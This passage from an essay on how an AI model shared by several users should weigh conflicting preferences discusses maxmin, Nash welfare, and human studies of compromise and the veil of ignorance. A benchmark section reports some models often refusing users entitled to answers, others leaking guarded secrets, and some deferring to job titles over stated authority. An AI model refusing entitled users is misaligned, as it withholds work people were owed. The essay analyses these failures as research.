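Suppose 100 people share an assistant, and 80 of them want brief answers while 20 want detailed ones. People with each preference are split evenly between two countries. Each person's utility is the fraction of answers in their preferred style. If the groups are the two countries, maxmin makes every answer brief, because that gives each country its highest possible average, 0.8, even though the 20 people who want detail have a utility of 0. If the groups are the two preferences, maxmin makes half of the answers brief.

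Neither result depends on how many people hold each preference. Maximising the Nash social welfare of the 100 individuals would make 80% of the answers brief, as in the shared radio example. This might be a reasonable compromise for a matter of style. If the 20 people needed detail because of a medical condition, there would be a stronger case for making at least half of the answers detailed.

Grouping people by their choices, as MaxMin-RLHF does, avoids the problem with countries but requires a developer to choose the number of groups. If the developer chooses two and 5% of people hold a third view, the method assigns each of them to whichever of the two reward models fits better, and they become a small minority within a group. The lower bound at the start of this section then applies to them. The method also puts each person in one group for all purposes, though someone may agree with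 one group about tone and with another about length.

Demographic categories are easier to explain, and people can check which ones include them. But members of a category may have little in common, and the categories overlap. The groups in the US survey included men, white people, Southerners, Protestants and Republicans, and one person can belong to all five. Equal averages across overlapping categories can hide very unequal treatment. Suppose utility ranges from 0 to 1, and a model gives Northern men and Southern women a utility of 1 but Southern men and Northern women a utility of 0. If the four groups are equal in size, then men, women, Northerners and Southerners all have an average utility of 0.5, and a fairness measure based on those four categories would show no inequality.

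The way a method represents a group also affects the minorities within it. When APPA's models predicted the distribution of a country's answers, a view held by 30% of Nigerians was part of the target, so a model could lose points by leaving it out. A single reward for all Nigerians would have blended that view with the others. Because each country had answered only some of the survey questions, the targets came from another model that predicts each group's answers from a few examples. Any errors in that model's predictions about a minority would pass into the training without appearing in the reported scores.

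Smaller groups reduce these problems but bring back others. A group of ten people supplies few comparisons, which makes its reward model unreliable. With groups of one, maxmin can optimize almost entirely for the user who is hardest to please, as it did with Cem. Splitting a group into two halves with the same preferences leaves the minimum unchanged, but under rules that use an average or a product over groups, it doubles that group's weight relative to the others.

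The four studies evaluated the trained models' answers with GPT models, formulas or predicted survey responses, and none asked members of the groups to judge them. A developer who had members' judgements could report how satisfaction varies within each group as well as the group's average, which would reveal the 20 people in the two-country example.

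## What people choose, and what current models do, when users conflict

A rule can satisfy attractive axioms and still give results that the people subject to it reject. Three groups of researchers have asked people to judge compromises or the rules that produce them, and a fourth has tested what language models do when their users disagree.

### The sum against the product

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people to advise an imaginary health department. Each question described three proposals and how much each would benefit three groups of equal size. Depending on the question, the benefit was a shorter wait, a shorter journey, a cheaper visit or more years to live. Participants picked the proposal they thought was the "best compromise".

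In one example, a proposal cuts the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and by $101 for each of the other two. A second cuts it by $51 for every group, and a third cuts it by $51 for one group and by $1 for each of the others. The first proposal has the largest sum of savings, at 203 compared with 153 for the second, while the second has the largest product, at 132,651 compared with 10,201 for the first.

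The participants were US workers on the online marketplace Mechanical Turk. To take part, they had to pass a chart-reading test, which 646 of 3,239 applicants did. In the main set of questions, every gain was 1, 51 or 101. These questions were answered by 102 people in each of four conditions. One condition gave only the numbers, and the other three added charts that showed the sums as areas, the products as volumes, or both.

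| Proposal chosen | With charts | Numbers only |
|---|---|---|
| When the rules disagreed: the product's choice | 67–76% | 54% |
| When the rules disagreed: the sum's choice | 11–18% | 17% |
| When the rules disagreed: neither rule's choice | 12–16% | 29% |
| When the rules agreed: the choice of both | 64–76% | 42% |

People clearly disliked raising the total by leaving one group with almost nothing. The evidence for the product in particular is weaker. When 1, 51 and 101 are the only possible gains, the product and leximin rank every outcome in the same order, so these questions cannot distinguish them. Moore and colleagues also report that people preferred the product to the minimum. They used these questions and a second set with gains drawn at random from 1 to 101, but only the second set can distinguish the product from leximin. A sum with a mild penalty for inequality, at two settings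 of the penalty, also chose the same proposal as the product in every case they analysed.

The study also treats amounts of money as utilities. A utilitarian who thought that the benefit of money grows with its square root would choose $51 for everyone, because the total benefit would be 21.4, compared with 21.1 for the unequal proposal. The zero point also affects which proposal has the higher product. If all three groups received another $30 whatever happened, and the department counted it, the unequal proposal would have the higher product, at 531,991 compared with 531,441. It seems unlikely that many participants would change their choice for that reason.

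Moore and colleagues gave the same questions to several language models. Given only the numbers, GPT-4 chose the proposal with the largest product in 63 of the 72 cases where the rules disagreed, and Claude 3 Opus did so in 67. Neither ever chose the one with the largest sum. When the rules agreed, though, GPT-4 picked their shared choice in only 16 of 40 cases (40%), about as often as people who saw no charts. Adding written explanations of the calculations, in place of charts, raised this to between 45% and 65%, still mostly below the human figures. GPT-4 could usually find the largest total or product when asked, so its failures were not due to an inability to calculate. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so their answers are weak evidence of what current models would choose.

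### Choosing a principle without knowing one's place

Moore's participants judged outcomes for other people, whereas those in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) chose a principle for an AI assistant that would affect their own results. The five online studies recruited 2,508 people and kept 2,101 after exclusions. Each person harvested trees in a group of four with three computer programs. The four positions ranged from a very poor field to a rich one, and an assistant could help with the harvest.

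Participants chose between two principles for the assistant. One was to help the players who were most disadvantaged at the start. The other was to collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players in the richer fields. Some knew their position when they chose, while others chose behind a "veil of ignorance", before learning which field they would get.

The veil made people more likely to choose help for the disadvantaged in four of the five studies. In the second study, with 890 recruits, it multiplied the odds of that choice by 2.6. If half of the people who knew their position chose it, about 72% of those behind the veil would. The multipliers in the other three studies were 9.3, 2.2 and 4.5, all with wide margins of error.

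After the game, the researchers moved everyone to a new position and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In the second study, among people whose old principle no longer served their interests, 66% of those who had chosen help for the disadvantaged behind the veil kept to it, compared with 30% of those who had chosen it knowing their position. For the principle of collecting the most trees, the figures were 29% and 33%.

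People behind the veil mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choices. One wrote that, because they didn't know which field would come up, "I might as well make it more fair for everyone." In the first study, references to fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% and political views for 2.5% or less. This counts against the idea that people chose to prioritize the worst-off only out of caution. But participants gave their reasons after choosing, and someone who has just picked the principle that helps the disadvantaged will naturally mention fairness, whatever led to the choice.

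Two of the studies complicate the explanation. In one, the veil still had an effect, though barely a statistically significant one, when participants knew that the other players were programs and so nobody else stood to lose. In the other, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B", leaving only charts of the results, and the effect was no longer statistically significant. With 235 recruits, that study could have missed a moderate effect, but its result suggests that words such as "disadvantaged" contributed to the effect.

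Participants in the experiment could not choose a compromise between the two principles, so it provides no evidence about Nash social welfare. It also included no one like Cem, for whom a tiny gain would require large losses for the others. Earlier laboratory work suggests that support for the worst-off has limits. Weidinger and colleagues cite studies by Frohlich and others in which people favoured a guaranteed minimum combined with some maximisation of the total.

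The researchers told PsyPost, in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), that they had tested only a harvesting scenario and that results might differ in other applications and cultures. Even if people everywhere endorsed the same principle, it could still be wrong, because people can share a prejudice, and hiding their position from them does not remove it. Endorsement can show that users would probably accept a rule even when it works against them, and that acceptance is a considerable advantage for an assistant whose users are free to leave.

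### Statements that a group can accept

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, tested different welfare functions in a working system. Small groups of people in the UK wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A 70-billion-parameter language model drafted 16 statements intended to win the group's agreement. A reward model predicted how far each member would agree with each draft, and a welfare function combined these predictions to pick one. Participants rated statements on a seven-point scale. The whole project involved 3,211 people in 746 groups.

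The system could use the average, product or minimum of the predicted ratings, or a function between them. In a separate experiment, Bakker and colleagues compared the functions and found no reliable difference in a group's average or lowest rating. Even using the minimum, which favors the most dissatisfied member, did not reliably make that member more satisfied.

This does not show that the functions are equivalent. If one draft would earn ratings of 7, 7, 7 and 2 and another would earn four 5s, the first has the higher average and the second has the higher minimum. But the system will choose differently under the two functions only if it produces both drafts and predicts their ratings well. All 16 drafts came from one model trained to find agreement, so the same draft may often have been best under every function. The predictions may also be a weakness, because Bakker and colleagues trained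 the reward model on pairwise comparisons and assumed, as MaxMin-RLHF does, that its scores were comparable between people.

Moore and colleagues found large differences because they selected questions on which the rules disagreed. When they applied the sum and the product to three existing datasets of moral judgements, the two rules recommended different options in only about 0.7% to 1.5% of cases. These rates depend heavily on how one turns the judgements into utilities. Still, both studies suggest that a shared assistant would often make the same choice under several rules, and that designers should look for situations where it wouldn't.

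Whose opinions the model received had a clearer effect than which welfare function it used. When Bakker and colleagues secretly left some members' opinions out of the model's input, those members were more likely to dissent from the resulting statement. A system therefore has to take in everyone's views before the choice of welfare function can help much.

### Present models with several users

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested whether present models can keep several users apart. They gave 26 models three kinds of synthetic workplace task:

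- Conflicting instructions. A chief executive might order a halt to a project while an engineer asks to continue it. The model has to work out which requests to accept, given each person's authority, and then carry them out.
- Confidential information. The model guards something like a salary database, answers the people entitled to use it and refuses everyone else, including those who falsely claim permission.
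- Scheduling. The model finds a meeting time by asking simulated users when they are free.

The table shows scores out of 100 for four of the stronger models. In the first column, a model loses points both for accepting requests it should refuse and for refusing requests it should accept.

| Model | Selecting requests | Carrying them out | Keeping secrets | Helping authorised users | Scheduling |
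|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

Even the best model at scheduling failed in a fifth of the conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never revealed a secret, but it often failed to help people who were entitled to an answer. Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful but revealed secrets more often, and its score for keeping them fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth.

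Models also carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 94.2% to 91.2% for GLM-5.3 and from 92.4% to 82.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. This comparison doesn't prove that the disagreement caused the errors, because the conflicting requests may have been harder to fulfil. Yang and colleagues checked this with four other models, most of them older, by giving each only the request of a top-ranking user. Accuracy rose by 11 points for Qwen3-30B and by 6 for GPT-4o-mini, barely changed for GPT-5.2 and fell by 7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other people's requests were therefore only part of the difficulty, and for some models they may have supplied useful context.

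In the scheduling control, where a single organiser answered for all the participants with the same calendars and constraints, success rose by 15 to 32 points for all four models. Keeping track of several people is therefore a weakness, at least for these models. The exact success rates are less dependable, because they fell by 3 to 28 points when a different language model played the users.

Another check tested whether models follow stated authority or infer it from job titles. The researchers gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior title and explained that authority came from responsibility for the task. Three of the four models did about as well as before, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored almost 7 points lower. An assistant with this bias could favour a senior user even when its designers had told it not to.

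In all these tasks, the researchers had decided whose request should prevail or had given the users equal weight. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested compliance with stated rules, not how models combine preferences in general. Their results don't show whether a current model would choose the sum, the product or the minimum for two users of equal standing. They do show a practical obstacle to all three, because an assistant that loses track of who wants what cannot reliably apply any welfare function.

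### The rules that developers publish

AI companies' rules for their models also deal with conflict mainly through authority. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions in a "chain of command", with OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from developers who build products on its models, then instructions from users. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, gives a broadly similar order of trust, with Anthropic first, then the businesses that deploy Claude, then their users. A business can also give different users authority over different matters, so that one decides on a project's design and another on its resources.

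Neither company appears to state a welfare function for users of equal standing. If Ana and Ben have the same authority and want the same hour, a ranking of roles cannot decide who gets it. Leaving the choice of welfare function to whoever deploys the assistant may be reasonable, since a household and a hospital may need different rules. But if the deployer doesn't choose one either, the model's training will determine the outcome.

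Yang and colleagues use a fixed hierarchy only for their test, and warn that building seniority into a real assistant could strengthen existing inequalities of power. They would instead base authority on things like ownership, delegation and consent, and let users contest the assistant's decisions.

### Norms instead of preferences

The experiments with payoffs leave out ownership, consent and much else that people argue about. Suppose the assistant has promised Ben the Friday slot, and Ana then asks for it because she would gain slightly more. The sum, the product and leximin depend only on the two users' utilities, so they give the promise no weight of its own. A designer could subtract a penalty from the utility of any outcome that breaks a promise, but would first need to decide how much promises matter, which the users' preferences may not determine.

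Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more generally to making combined preferences the goal of an AI system. They propose that the people affected negotiate norms for each role that AI systems play, as drivers share the rules of the road. They argue that people who rate a model's answers for harmfulness are judging one quality of the answers, so adding up the ratings does not measure how well off the answers would make anyone. They also argue that any company or government able to build a system that serves everybody's preferences impartially has little incentive to do so, while parties with different interests may all gain from a shared set of limits. Finally, a system that follows a list of norms has less to learn than one that must learn the preferences of everyone it affects.

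They still see a use for formulas. They distinguish the procedure a system follows from the standard that makes its results right. For example, a developer might give most weight to the strongest objection just because the people most exposed to a harm tend to know most about it. On this view, maxmin could be a good way to process ratings even if it isn't the correct theory of fairness.

But someone still has to choose the norms. Suppose Ana and Ben could either take turns, which gives them utilities of (5, 2), or have the assistant always do the most urgent task first. The urgency norm wastes less of their time, but more of the urgent tasks are Ana's, so the utilities are (7, 1.5). Urgency has the higher sum (8.5 to 7) and the higher product (10.5 to 10), while taking turns has the higher minimum (2 to 1.5) and is therefore the maxmin choice. Ana and Ben now disagree about norms instead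 of hours, and the rules for resolving their disagreement are the same as before.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider whether it is enough for a fair agreement on norms that everyone gains relative to a fair starting position and the terms treat the parties symmetrically. This is close to Nash's approach, and it requires a view about which starting position is fair. They lean toward a more demanding test, that no one could reasonably reject the grounds for the norm. Ben might reject going by urgency because it leaves him with less, and Ana might reject taking turns because it wastes time, so this test still requires a judgement about whose complaint is stronger.

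If people cannot agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest following the norms they would hypothetically have agreed on, or letting each party run a separate system where this does little harm to others. The first option needs a theory of what people would accept, which bargaining theory tries to provide. The second works for Ana and Ben only if both can afford an assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people will find it easier to agree on norms than on a scale for comparing everyone's gains. This is plausible, since Ana and Ben could accept taking turns without agreeing on how much an hour is worth to each of them.

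The objection succeeds against any system based only on preferences. People still need a rule to settle disputes, but the objection can change when they apply one. Two new housemates who adopt a norm for the coming year may not know whose tasks will be urgent, like Weidinger's participants behind the veil. Housemates who have shared an assistant for years know who would gain from each norm, so they will probably bargain over it as they would over the hours.
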